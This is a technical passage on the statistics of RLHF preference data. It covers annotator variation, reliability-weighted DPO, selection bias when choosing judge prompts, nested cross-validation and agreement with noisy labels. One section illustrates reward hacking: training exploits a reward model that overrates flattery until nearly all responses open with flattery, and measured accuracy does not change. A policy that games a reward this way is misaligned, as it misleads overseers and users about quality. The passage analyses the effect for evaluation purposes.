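With a standard deviation of 1.5, this estimate is 25% too small. Real annotators can differ this much. In the safety verdicts that Homan and colleagues analysed, the annotators' standard deviation was about 0.85 on a scale where the residual standard deviation is 1. The equivalent formula for that scale, 1/√(1 + 0.85²), gives a factor of about 0.76, which is a shrinkage of 24%.

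Careless labelling also shrinks coefficients. In the annotator model from *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a careful label follows the true preference probability and a careless one is a coin flip. If one label in five is careless, an 80% preference appears as 74%, and the log-odds fall from 1.39 to 1.05, again by about 25%. Stronger preferences shrink more, because even an obviously better response can't win more than 90% of the labels, which limits the log-odds to 2.2.

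Whether the shrinkage is a bias depends on the estimand. A developer who wants to predict the choice of a random member of the public needs the pooled curve, because it describes how a mixed population responds to risk. But the pooled coefficient underestimates the effect of risk on any one person. The size of rewards also matters during RLHF, which usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original language model. Making all rewards 25% too small has the same effect as making that penalty a third stronger.

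### One free parameter per annotator

The obvious remedy, estimating an intercept for every annotator, works with many labels per annotator but can fail badly with few, even if there are many annotators. Statisticians call this failure the incidental-parameter problem.

Suppose each annotator judges one low-risk question (x = 0) and one high-risk question (x = 1), and the model estimates every α_a together with β.

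1. An annotator who gives the same answer twice gets an intercept of plus or minus infinity and provides no information about β.
2. An annotator who chooses the cautious answer once gets an intercept of −β/2, the value at which the two predicted probabilities add up to 1.
3. The model then predicts the cautious answer on the high-risk question with probability σ(β/2), and it chooses β so that this matches the observed share among these annotators.
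4. The true share among them is σ(β). The model therefore sets β̂/2 equal to β, and its estimate is 2β.

If the true β is 1, then 73% of the annotators who gave different answers to the two questions chose caution on the high-risk one, and the model estimates β as 2. Adding more annotators wouldn't correct this error, because each would add another intercept to estimate and only two more labels.

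With m labels per annotator, the estimate is too large by a factor of roughly m/(m − 1) when the true effect is small. The excess is roughly 25% for five labels and 2.6% for 40, so ten free intercepts would add little bias in the running example.

Giving each annotator separate feature weights is more dangerous. With 20 features, we would have to estimate 200 parameters for the ten annotators from 400 labels. Even if an annotator's 40 labels were coin flips, there would be a 50% chance that some set of 20 weights fits them all perfectly, and real preferences make a perfect fit more likely. When the fit is perfect, the estimated weights are infinite.

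### Conditional likelihood and partial pooling

There are two standard remedies. Conditional likelihood removes the intercepts instead of estimating them. It takes as given that an annotator chose the cautious answer on s of m questions, and asks only which s questions those were:

P(choices | s) = exp(β Σ xⱼyⱼ) / Σ_S exp(β Σ_{j in S} xⱼ),

where yⱼ is 1 for a cautious choice and S runs over all sets of s questions. The intercept appears in every term and cancels. With one cautious choice out of two, the formula reduces to σ(β), so the estimate in the example is the correct 1. The calculation resembles a Bradley–Terry comparison between the two questions, in which the annotator's general leaning drops out in the same way as generosity does. With 20 cautious choices out of 40, the denominator has about 138 billion terms, but a simple recursion adds them up in under a thousand steps.

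Partial pooling keeps the intercepts but treats them as draws from a common distribution, usually normal, and estimates its spread from the data. The fewer labels an annotator gave, the more the model pulls that person's intercept towards the average. If the intercepts have a standard deviation of 1.5 and an annotator's choices are about evenly split, that person's own labels get a weight of roughly 96% with 40 labels and 53% with two.

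| | Conditional likelihood | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators who always give the same answer | Contribute nothing | Contribute |
| Assumption about how intercepts vary | None | A distribution, often normal |
| Cautious annotators get the riskier questions | No bias | Bias, unless the model also includes each annotator's average x |
| Predictions for a new annotator | None | Yes, by averaging over the distribution |
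| Personal weights on features | Doesn't remove them | Can pull them towards the average too |

Partial pooling is usually more practical for a reward model because it can describe both individual annotators and the population. But with ten annotators, the estimated spread between them is very uncertain, and so is the amount of pooling.

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows why a person's first few labels deserve limited weight. The study used four annotators, who labelled pairs of sentences and explained their decisions in writing. A classifier identified the annotator 57% of the time from one label and explanation (chance is 25%), and 96% of the time from the average of 50. The explanations probably reveal more than labels alone would. To imitate the annotators, the researchers trained a separate set of additional model weights for each one, with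 no pooling. They tested the results on new items from the same four people, and the method provides no weights for a fifth person.

### Prolific annotators

The usual training loss adds one term per label, so an annotator's influence grows with the number of labels they give. In the earlier example of an uneven workload, two annotators gave 120 labels each and eight gave 20 each, so the first two account for 60% of the terms in the loss.

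Suppose two of ten annotators supply 60% of the labels. These two choose the longer response 80% of the time, and the other eight choose it 40% of the time. The longer response is then chosen in 64% of the labels, and the reward model learns to score longer responses higher. If every annotator counted equally, the share would be only 48%.

Dividing each annotator's loss by their number of labels gives everyone equal influence. The cost is more noise, because each label from a less active annotator now counts six times as much as one from a prolific annotator. For a simple average, the noise within annotators is as large as with 240 equally weighted labels. A compromise is to weight annotator a by

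n_a / (1 + (n_a − 1)ρ),

which minimises the variance of an average if workload and taste are unrelated. In this example ρ is about 0.10, so the two prolific annotators get 25% of the total weight, and the estimated share of choices for the longer response is 50%.

Weighting annotators by reliability can still leave those with more labels with more influence on the reward model. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes multiplying each annotator's part of the loss by a score for how consistently they answer over time and under different wordings and orderings. If that part is a sum over labels, an annotator with 120 labels and a reliability of 0.5 still has three times the influence of a perfectly reliable one with 20.

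### What majority voting discards

Many teams combine several labels on an item into one majority label before training, so a vote of 6 to 4 and a vote of 10 to 0 produce the same label. This inflates the score differences the model learns, because a majority is more predictable than a single person. If 70% of people prefer y₁, the true score difference is 0.85. A majority of three annotators chooses y₁ 78% of the time, so a model trained on majority labels learns a difference of 1.29. With nine annotators it learns 2.21, so adding annotators makes the bias worse.

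Reward models can be trained on soft labels, which give the share of annotators who chose each response, instead of on the majority choice. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using Llama 3.2 3B trained on MultiPref data. Majority labels gave higher accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark (75.9% against 71.7%), but soft labels did better on another benchmark, PPE-P (59.3% against 57.1%). The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.236 on PPE-P with soft labels and 0.295 with majority labels. A model that always predicts 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the majority-label result because lower scores are better.

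But a Bradley–Terry model has only one way to represent a split vote, which is to give the two responses similar scores. It can't distinguish two responses that everyone finds about equally good from two that people feel strongly about in opposite directions. To separate these cases, some researchers give every response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

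where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Comparisons alone can't determine r and s, because doubling all of them leaves every probability unchanged.

Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two labels per response, which record whether it clears a low and a high quality threshold. With thresholds at −1 and 1, if 98% of judgements place a response above the low threshold and 50% place it above the high one, then r is 1 and s is about 1. If the shares are 84% and 50%, r is still 1 but s is 2, meaning opinions of the response vary more.

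Adding extra labels raised accuracy on RewardBench to between 78% and 82% in the same experiment, compared with 73.2% for the model with means and standard deviations but no extra labels. However, the extra labels came from another reward model or from language models acting as judges, and the competing models didn't receive them. Much of the gain may therefore come from copying stronger models rather than from representing disagreement.

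Pairwise choices cannot identify how preferences are distributed among different kinds of annotators, but rankings of at least three responses can, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), which cites a proof by Qin and colleagues. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if half ranked them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A. But nobody in the first population ranks B first, while half of the second does. One ranking from each person would distinguish the two populations, and so would all three comparisons from each person if the team keeps the annotator IDs.

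### Training with estimated reliability

Several recent methods estimate each annotator's reliability while training the model. Most use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same log loss and scores each response by how much more likely it has become since training began, so the biases above apply to DPO too.

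Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that each comparison has a correct answer, which annotator a reports with probability η_a. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. For each label, calculate the probability that it is correct, w = pη_a / (pη_a + (1 − p)(1 − η_a)), where p is the model's current probability for the chosen response.
2. Train the model with the loss −[w log p + (1 − w) log(1 − p)].
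3. Set η_a to the average w of that annotator's labels.

Suppose the model gives the chosen response a probability of 20%. If the annotator's reliability is 0.9, w is 0.69 and the label still mostly counts as given. If the reliability is 0.6, w is 0.27 and training pushes the model towards the response the annotator rejected.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* estimates reliability by comparing annotators with one another instead of with the model. It estimates how often each annotator answers "first", "second" or "tie" for each possible correct answer. It then infers the correct answers, drops the ties, and gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. A comparison gets a weight of 0.88 if four equally reliable annotators all agree, and 0.50 if they split 2–2.

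Both methods improved results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with those of a reference model. The table shows win rates adjusted for length.

| Study and training data | Model | Plain DPO | With estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, MultiPref | Llama 3 8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| Cao and colleagues, MultiPref | Mistral 7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
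| *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment*, MultiPref | Llama 3 8B | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment*, MultiPref | Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment*, HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment*, HelpSteer2 | Qwen2.5 7B | 44.3% | 46.4% |

It is less clear that knowing the annotators produced these gains. In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues had no annotator IDs and treated all labels as the work of a single annotator. DPO still improved by 7.0 points with Mistral and 3.3 with Llama, about as much as with individual reliabilities on MultiPref. HelpSteer2 has no IDs either, so the second study used each label's position in the list as a stand-in. Its method also raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12% to 29%, so part of the improvement may come from dropping ambiguous comparisons. (Simply dropping the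 comparisons that annotators felt least sure about helped less, with a win rate of 36.1% for Llama.)

The gains also vary with the initial reliability setting. With Mistral, the improvement was 7 points at 0.9, but between 2.4 and 2.9 points at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99.

Small datasets make annotators' reliability hard to estimate. In version A of the running example, no two annotators share an item, so we can't compare them with one another. RE-PO could still compare each annotator with the model, but the estimates would be noisy. Suppose the model correctly puts the preference on every item at 70%. An annotator with a reliability of 0.9 would choose the option the model rates higher 66% of the time, compared with 50% for an annotator with a reliability of 0.5. With 40 labels, the agreement rate has a standard error of about 7.5 points, which corresponds to about 19 points in estimated reliability.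 Partial pooling would pull these estimates towards the average.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) compensates for the lack of shared items by showing users one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's response more often, while careless users choose at random. But a user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style would look careless.

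### Mistakes and minority opinions

The same objection applies to every method that assumes one correct answer. Suppose ten annotators all work carefully, but seven choose the longer response 80% of the time and three choose the shorter one 80% of the time. RE-PO's likelihood is highest when the longer response is correct and the three dissenters have a reliability of 0.2 or less. RE-PO would then treat most of the dissenters' labels as votes for the response they rejected.

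Estimating reliability for each comparison instead of each annotator runs into a limit on what one label can reveal. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a label that is equally likely to be a faithful report of someone's preference or a reversed one. Even if the true score difference d is known, the best possible method misjudges which it is with probability

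1 / (1 + exp(|d|)).

For an item with a 70–30 split, a single label has a 30% chance of being reversed, meaning that it goes against the majority. Identifying every reversed label in a dataset of n labels requires score differences larger than about ln n. With 400 labels, this threshold is 6.0, so more than 99.7% of people would have to agree on every item.

Their more modest method leaves every label that the model agrees with at full weight, and reduces the weight of, or reverses, only those that the model clearly contradicts. In an experiment with 10% to 30% reversed labels, its win rate didn't fall as the share of reversed labels grew, and was higher than that of ordinary DPO with clean labels. However, this test favours the method because reversed labels have a correct answer, whereas the labels from the three annotators who like short responses aren't mistakes that a method could correct.

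A test on new annotators could show whether a method has removed errors or opinions, but none of these studies reports one. PPE-P comes closest to such a test because its labels are votes by Chatbot Arena users, whereas AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model as the judge. The version of Fang and colleagues' method that did well on RewardBench with labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash (80.4%) scored 58.2% on PPE-P, slightly below the plain model with soft labels (59.3%).

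If the public is divided in the same way as the seven and the three in the example, people choose the longer response 62% of the time. A pooled model predicts 62% and has a log loss of 0.66 on new annotators. A model that has reversed the minority's labels predicts at least 80% and has a log loss of at least 0.75, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by always predicting 50%. Both models favour the longer response every time, so both are 62% accurate, and the test can distinguish them only by log loss.

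## Choosing models, judge prompts and thresholds on the same small dataset

Teams usually try several training settings, or several wordings of a judge prompt (the instructions for a language model that acts as a safety evaluator), compare them on the same few hundred labels, and report the best score. That score is too high on average, even if every test was unbiased.

### How much the winner's score is inflated

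Suppose a team tests 20 judge prompts on the 400 labels, and each of them would agree with 70% of labels in the long run. If the labels are independent, each measured score is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The winner is simply the prompt with the luckiest error. If any two of the K errors have a correlation of r, the winner's score is too high by an average of

excess = e_K × SE × √(1 − r),

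where SE is the standard error of one score and e_K is the average of the largest of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 prompts, e_K is 1.87. With independent errors, the excess is 4.3 points and the winner looks 74.3% accurate.

The errors would be independent only if the team tested each prompt on its own 400 labels. When all the prompts share the same labels, an odd label lowers most of their scores. Shifting all 20 scores equally gives no prompt an advantage, so only the part of the error that differs between prompts contributes to the excess. With a correlation of 0.75, meaning any two prompts give different answers on about 10.5% of items, the excess falls to 2.1 points.

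| Candidates | e_K | Excess, independent errors (points) | Excess, correlation 0.75 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.7 | 2.9 |

Differences in carelessness between annotators cancel, as in the earlier comparison of two reward models. With a ρ of 0.05, the standard error of each score rises to 3.9 points, but the excess stays at about 2.1.

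Tastes that favour particular prompts don't cancel. Suppose each prompt departs from the usual answer of the others on 5.6% of items. On those items, half of the population sides with it 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, and the halves are different for each prompt. All 20 prompts are still 70% accurate in the population, but some will happen to suit the ten people on the panel. The excess is now 2.9 points, and more labels from the same people do little to reduce it. With 4,000 labels, it would fall to 0.7 points without such tastes but only to 2.1 with them. (If the company will keep these ten annotators, a prompt that suits them is a real advantage.)

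### Selection that is easy to miss

A list of 20 prompts at least makes the number of candidates clear. Many other choices have the same effect without looking like a competition:

- **Checkpoints and seeds.** The team saves the model at several points during training, or trains it from several random starting points, and keeps the version that does best on the test labels. Neighbouring checkpoints give nearly the same answers, so they add less excess than separate training runs.
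- **Hyperparameters.** These are settings that the team fixes before training, such as the learning rate or the number of passes over the data.
- **Edits to a judge prompt.** A developer reads the items on which the judge disagreed with people, rewrites the prompt, and keeps the change if agreement rises. Every discarded version was a candidate, although few teams record how many there were.
- **Decision thresholds.** A safety evaluator often gives a score, and the team chooses the cut-off above which an output counts as harmful. If the score is pure noise and half of the 400 outputs are harmful, the best cut-off will still give an accuracy of about 53% on average.
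- **Exclusion of annotators.** Dropping the two annotators who agree least with the model raises the agreement rate in the running example from 70% to about 74%. Even if all ten annotators were equally likely to agree with the model, the rate would rise to about 72%.

Excluding careless annotators can be justified, but the criterion has to be independent of the model's answers, such as whether annotators fail to repeat their own earlier judgements.

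### Measurements of the bias

In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) measured the effect on data with nothing to learn. They generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 random features, so every classifier had a true error of 50%. For each dataset, they tuned a classifier by choosing the settings with the lowest cross-validation error.

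That lowest error averaged 37.8% for one type of classifier and 41.7% for another, so the estimates were 12.2 and 8.3 points too optimistic. It was below 30% on 18.5% of the datasets for the first classifier and 22.2% for the second. (The abstract gives 38% instead of the 22.2% in the results table.) The first classifier had one setting to tune and the second had two.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, found a much smaller bias on 13 standard benchmarks, most of which had between 140 and 1,000 training examples. They tuned two hyperparameters, either once on all the data before cross-validation or separately within each training fold. Tuning on all the data made the error look lower on every benchmark, by 0.02 to 1.19 points. This bias was often as large as the differences between competing learning methods.

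The strength of the signal probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. When some settings are clearly better than others, luck has less influence on which one scores best. *Improving the Robustness of Variable Selection and Predictive Performance* reports that AUC values from the cross-validation used for tuning were most inflated when the signal was weak or the sample was small. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty* reports that the bias can be negligible if a team compares only a few stable models. The 400 labels in the running example carry about as much information as 136 independent ones, so the team shouldn't assume that its bias will be as small as on the larger benchmarks.

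Selection can also make the chosen model worse. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of a classifier, one with a single scale setting for all features and one with a separate setting for each. The second version can match the first by setting all its scales equal, so with perfect tuning it would never do worse. On a heart disease dataset with 170 training examples and 13 features, the second version had a better cross-validation score (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but a higher test error (22.8% against 16.7%). Its test error was significantly lower than the first version's on only one of the 13 benchmarks.

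One recommendation for very small datasets is to avoid selection altogether, for example by averaging over the possible settings. A team with 20 judge prompts could take a majority vote among them.

### Nested cross-validation for selection

If the team does select, it can treat the selection as part of training and repeat it inside every fold, which is called nested cross-validation. A method for calculating intervals has the same name but doesn't choose between models. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* points out that Stone described the selection procedure before Varma and Simon did.

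Suppose the team wants to choose among 20 training settings with version A of the running example, and needs the accuracy on new annotators:

1. Set aside one annotator, with all 40 of their labels. This is the outer fold.
2. Divide the other nine annotators into nine inner folds, one person in each.
3. For each of the 20 settings, train on eight of these annotators (320 labels) and score the model on the ninth. Repeat until each of the nine has been the test once.
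4. Choose the setting with the best average inner score, then discard the scores.
5. Train a model with that setting on all nine annotators (360 labels), and score it on the annotator from step 1.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 with each of the other annotators set aside, and average the ten outer scores.
7. To get the final model, select a setting by ordinary cross-validation over all ten annotators and train on all 400 labels. Report the average from step 6 as its estimated accuracy.

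The annotator in step 5 did not influence which setting was chosen, so a lucky inner score can't inflate the outer score. In version B, both loops would also have to keep test items out of the training data.

Both the inner and outer folds need to be grouped by annotator. If the inner folds split each annotator's labels between training and test, step 4 will favour settings that help the model recognise individual annotators. The outer score would correctly show that the resulting model does poorly on new people, but the team would have chosen a poor model.

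It is fine for different settings to win in the ten outer rounds, because the estimate applies to the whole procedure and not to one setting. If seven different settings win, the team can't tell from the data which of them is better and might as well use the cheapest.

The procedure needs 1,101 training runs once duplicates are removed, compared with 201 for ordinary cross-validation and a final model. For judge prompts that need no training, it adds almost no computation, because the team runs all 20 prompts on the 400 items once, stores the answers, and repeats only the selection.

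Nested cross-validation removed the optimism in Varma and Simon's experiments. On the random data, its error estimate for the first classifier averaged 54.2%, compared with a true error of 50%. A likely cause of the difference is the leave-one-out bias described earlier, since the two classes were equal in size. Varma and Simon attribute it to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but this can't be right, because no amount of random data would bring the error below 50%. On data with ten informative features, the second classifier's nested estimate was 35.3% and its true error was 32.0%.

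### Locked test sets and correction formulas

Nested cross-validation can only repeat choices that a computer can make. A developer who has read all 400 labels while rewriting a judge prompt can't forget one annotator's labels and rewrite the prompt without them. In that case, the team needs a locked test set, which nobody looks at until every choice is final. *Validation strategies for target prediction methods* also recommends an external test after a model has been selected, because internal cross-validation scores are often too optimistic.

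A locked set also measures the finished model, but it leaves fewer labels for development. If the team locks away the labels from two of its ten annotators, the standard error on those 80 labels is 8.8 points, compared with 3.9 for all ten annotators. Collecting new labels from new people is better. The set is no longer locked once the team responds to a disappointing result by making more changes.

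The third option is to keep the ordinary score and subtract an estimate of the bias. The formula for the excess is one such correction, but it assumes that all the candidates are equally good. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of τ, and s is the part of the standard error that isn't shared between them, the average excess is

e_K × s² / √(s² + τ²).

Suppose a team compares 20 prompts whose scores have a standard error s of 1.15 points and whose true quality has a standard deviation τ of 2 points. On average, the winner scores 4.3 points above the mean prompt. About 3.2 points of that lead are real and 1.1 are luck. Subtracting 2.1 points, the lead expected from luck if all the prompts were equally good, would therefore be too much. The team can estimate τ² by subtracting s² from the variance of the 20 scores, but ten annotators give only a rough estimate of s if they differ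 in which prompts they prefer.

Ryan and Robert Tibshirani proposed measuring the gap in each fold between the overall winner's error and the lowest error any candidate had in that fold, then adding the average gap to the winner's error. This can overcorrect badly on small datasets, because luck has more influence in a single fold than in the whole dataset. For 20 equally good prompts and ten folds of 40 labels, the correction would be about 4.6 points when it should be 2.1.

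All of these methods work poorly with very few annotators. With three, each inner model in the nested procedure is trained on one person's labels. Even for a fixed model, 400 labels divided equally among three annotators give a 95% margin of about ±27 points with the t correction, and five annotators give about ±14. An excess of two or three points is small compared with either margin. There is no sharp minimum, but with five annotators or fewer, the team would do better to fix one candidate in advance and spend its money on recruiting more annotators. Even with ten, a panel split exactly between strict and lenient people can produce misleading results in both loops, as it did in leave-one-annotator-out validation.

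If the team mainly wants to know whether the winner is better than a simple default, paired resampling of their scores is more useful than either score alone. The comparison should repeat the selection in each resample, or it will still include any advantage the winner gained by chance during selection.

### Optimising a policy against the reward model

Selection continues when the team uses its chosen reward model to train a language model, called the policy. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the team keeps the one with the highest reward. That response is probably better than average, but its reward is probably also too high, just as the winning judge prompt's score was partly due to luck. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, also selects for high reward, over many training steps.

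Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, describe the simplest case, in which the reward is the true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with variances σ²_r and σ²_z, the share of an increase in reward that reflects a real improvement is

g = σ²_r / (σ²_r + σ²_z).

The same two variances determine how often the reward model ranks two responses correctly. Wen and colleagues calculate this numerically, but it has a simple form:

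accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√g)/π.

At 70% accuracy, g is 0.35, so about a third of any gain in reward is real. The share is 65% at 80% accuracy and 90% at 90% accuracy. These are accuracies against true quality. The same reward model would agree less often with individual human labels, because the labels are noisy.

In this simple case, more reward always means a better response on average, although the improvement is smaller than it looks. The policy can get worse only if the reward model's errors follow a pattern it can exploit. Suppose 1% of responses open with flattery, which annotators dislike but the reward model scores very highly. About 2% of test pairs then contain exactly one flattering response. Misranking all of these pairs lowers the reward model's accuracy by about 1.4 points, which is less than the standard error with 400 labels. Training can then raise the share of flattering responses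 from 1% to nearly 100%. The measured accuracy stays the same during training because neither the reward model nor its test set changes.

### Held-out accuracy and policy quality

Two studies from 2024 established the basic pattern, though they are now mostly of historical interest because they used small models. In one, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different shares of reversed labels. They treated each in turn as the true measure of quality and optimised policies against the others. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

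For PPO, accuracy predicted the outcome better when the test compared very good responses with average ones than when it compared average responses with poor ones. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because PPO moves the policy towards highly rated responses, so errors among those responses matter most.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine reward models to label data for DPO training of Llama 3.1 8B, then collected 12,190 votes on the resulting policies from Chatbot Arena users. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original model, though within the margin of error. Accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of a policy's score, and their benchmark reached a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the policy's score better than its average did. Among these nine models, scores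 on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with policy quality.

With only nine policies, a 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared dozens of combinations of measures and categories on those nine policies, so the best combination will look better than it is, as the best of 20 judge prompts would.

Reward models with similar accuracy can produce policies that perform very differently. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. Their accuracies differed by less than a percentage point on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, for example). When Lai and colleagues used each model to train a policy starting from Qwen3 8B, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

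The reward model behind the collapse more often chose the right response for the wrong reason, such as preferring an answer for its bullet points when its empathy made it better. On HelpSteer3, this happened in 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the other reward model. This could plausibly explain the collapse, but the comparison involves only two reward models, and another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them.

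*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) uses a larger sample of 17 reward models, each used to train a policy from the same starting point. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark, M-RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark explained more than 60%. Held-out accuracy is therefore much more useful when the test resembles the task the policy is trained for.

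*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models work much better in RLHF when they come from the same model family as the policy, so the reward model with the highest score may not produce the best policy. It still reports a strong correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-n results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims a significantly higher correlation than other benchmarks for both best-of-n and PPO. Both papers, like that of Frick and colleagues, test their own benchmarks, so independent comparisons would be more convincing.

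A team with a few hundred labels can use accuracy to reject a bad reward model, but it can't reliably choose between two that differ by a point or two. It should keep some of its annotation budget for the trained policy's own responses. For example, 20 new annotators could each compare ten pairs of responses, one from before training and one from after. With a ρ of 0.05, the 95% margin on the policy's win rate is about ±9 points, so the team could detect a collapse but not confirm a small improvement.

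## Measuring accuracy against disagreeing annotators

If a reward model agrees with 70% of the labels in a test, some of those labels may be wrong, so its true accuracy could be higher or lower than 70%, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes as the annotators. On some items, people disagree for good reasons, so there is no single correct answer to score against.

### Agreement with imperfect labels

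Suppose for now that every comparison has a correct answer. The model gives it on a share a of the items, and the reference label gives it on a share q. With only two possible answers, model and label agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

agreement = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q).

A model that is right 90% of the time, scored against labels that are right 85% of the time, therefore agrees with them 0.765 + 0.015 = 78% of the time. A perfect model would score only 85%. Measured differences between models also shrink, since each point of accuracy adds only 2q − 1 = 0.7 points of agreement.

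If the team knows q, it can solve for the accuracy:

a = (agreement − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1).

In the running example, an agreement of 70% implies an accuracy of 79% if q is 0.85, and 83% if q is 0.80. With a q of 0.85, the correction also divides the standard error by 0.7, so the 3.9 points for version A become 5.6. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a correction of this kind to estimate accuracy against human labels from accuracy against machine-generated ones. (Correcting a harm rate takes separate error rates for harmful and harmless items.)

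The team can estimate q if several annotators judge the same items, as in version B. Two equally accurate annotators with independent errors agree on a share q² + (1 − q)² of items, so 74.5% agreement implies q = 0.85. If annotators tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often and this estimate of q is too high.

### Shared errors

Without the assumption of independence, agreement depends on w, the share of items that the model and the label both get wrong:

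agreement = a + q − 1 + 2w.

For the model and labels above, agreement is 75% + 2w. If the errors are independent, w is 1.5% and agreement is 78%, as before. If the labels are wrong on every item that the model gets wrong, w is 10% and agreement is 95%. The model's accuracy is 90% in both cases.

Shared errors can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose binary labels are 85% accurate. A model that makes exactly the same errors as the labels is also 85% accurate but scores 100% against them, while a model with 95% accuracy and independent errors scores 81.5%.

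Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove that agreement can't exceed accuracy if, on the items that the reference gets wrong, the model is more likely to give the correct answer than any particular wrong one. With two possible answers, the model has to be right on more than half of those items. In the example, it is right on 90% of them when errors are independent, so its 78% agreement is a safe lower limit for its accuracy. When all its errors coincide with the labels' errors, it is right on only a third of those items, so its 95% agreement is not a safe lower limit.

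They also prove an upper limit on the average annotator's accuracy, which is the square root of the mean agreement over all pairs of annotators. This holds if annotators are at least as likely to be right when a colleague is right. For ten annotators who agree with one another 74.5% of the time, the limit is 88%. (The proof counts each person's agreement with themselves as 100%.)

In *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024) extend the agreement formula to more than two classes and add a term J for the extra agreement that comes from shared answers. In the example with fully shared errors, J is 17 points. They estimated J for language models on six annotation tasks, using the items on which three trained annotators agreed as a stand-in for the truth. For the best model on each task, J was within one point of zero on four of the six tasks. That is reassuring,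 but the method can't detect a mistake that all three annotators and the model share.

### Training and testing with one pool of annotators

The 95% case can easily arise when the same pool of annotators labels both the training data and the test data. Suppose that on 10% of items one response sounds confident but is factually wrong, and every annotator prefers it. On the other items, each annotator errs independently about once in 18, so each is right on 85% of all items.

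A reward model trained on many of the annotators' labels averages out their slips but learns to prefer confident answers, so it is right 90% of the time. On new labels from the same pool it scores 95%, because it matches the label on the 85% of items where both are right and on the 10% where all the annotators are wrong.

Many teams check a result by reviewing the items where the model and label disagree. In this example, the disagreements are all slips by the annotators, so correcting them would make the result worse by raising the model's score to 100%. The model's errors are among the items where it agrees with the label, and the team will only find them if it also has someone check the facts on a random sample of those items.

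Splitting the data by annotator can't reveal a mistake that all the annotators share. *JABER* (2026) proposes a quality-control method that considers two explanations when annotators agree, either that the label is correct or that they share a bias, and updates the probability of each as new judgements arrive.

A panel of language-model judges provides less independent evidence than its size suggests. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label three datasets, judging either whether one statement follows from another or which of two explanations is more plausible. The models' errors were so strongly correlated that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

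### Items without a single correct answer

The formulas above need a correct answer for every item. If 70% of careful annotators prefer y₁ and 30% prefer y₂, a and q have no clear meaning, and the team has to decide what the model should predict. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, distinguishes three targets, each with its own best possible score. For the 70–30 item, they work out as follows:

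| Target | Best possible result | Result if the model gives y₁ a probability of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Label of one random annotator | 70% agreement | 70% agreement |
| Majority of three random annotators | 78% agreement | 78% agreement |
| Distribution of labels | Log loss of 0.61 | Log loss of 0.76 |

Only the third target penalises the model for overconfidence. It also records which minority answers people give. Li and colleagues describe an item for which 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third. Under a single reference label, the second and third answers are equally wrong, although three times as many people choose the second.

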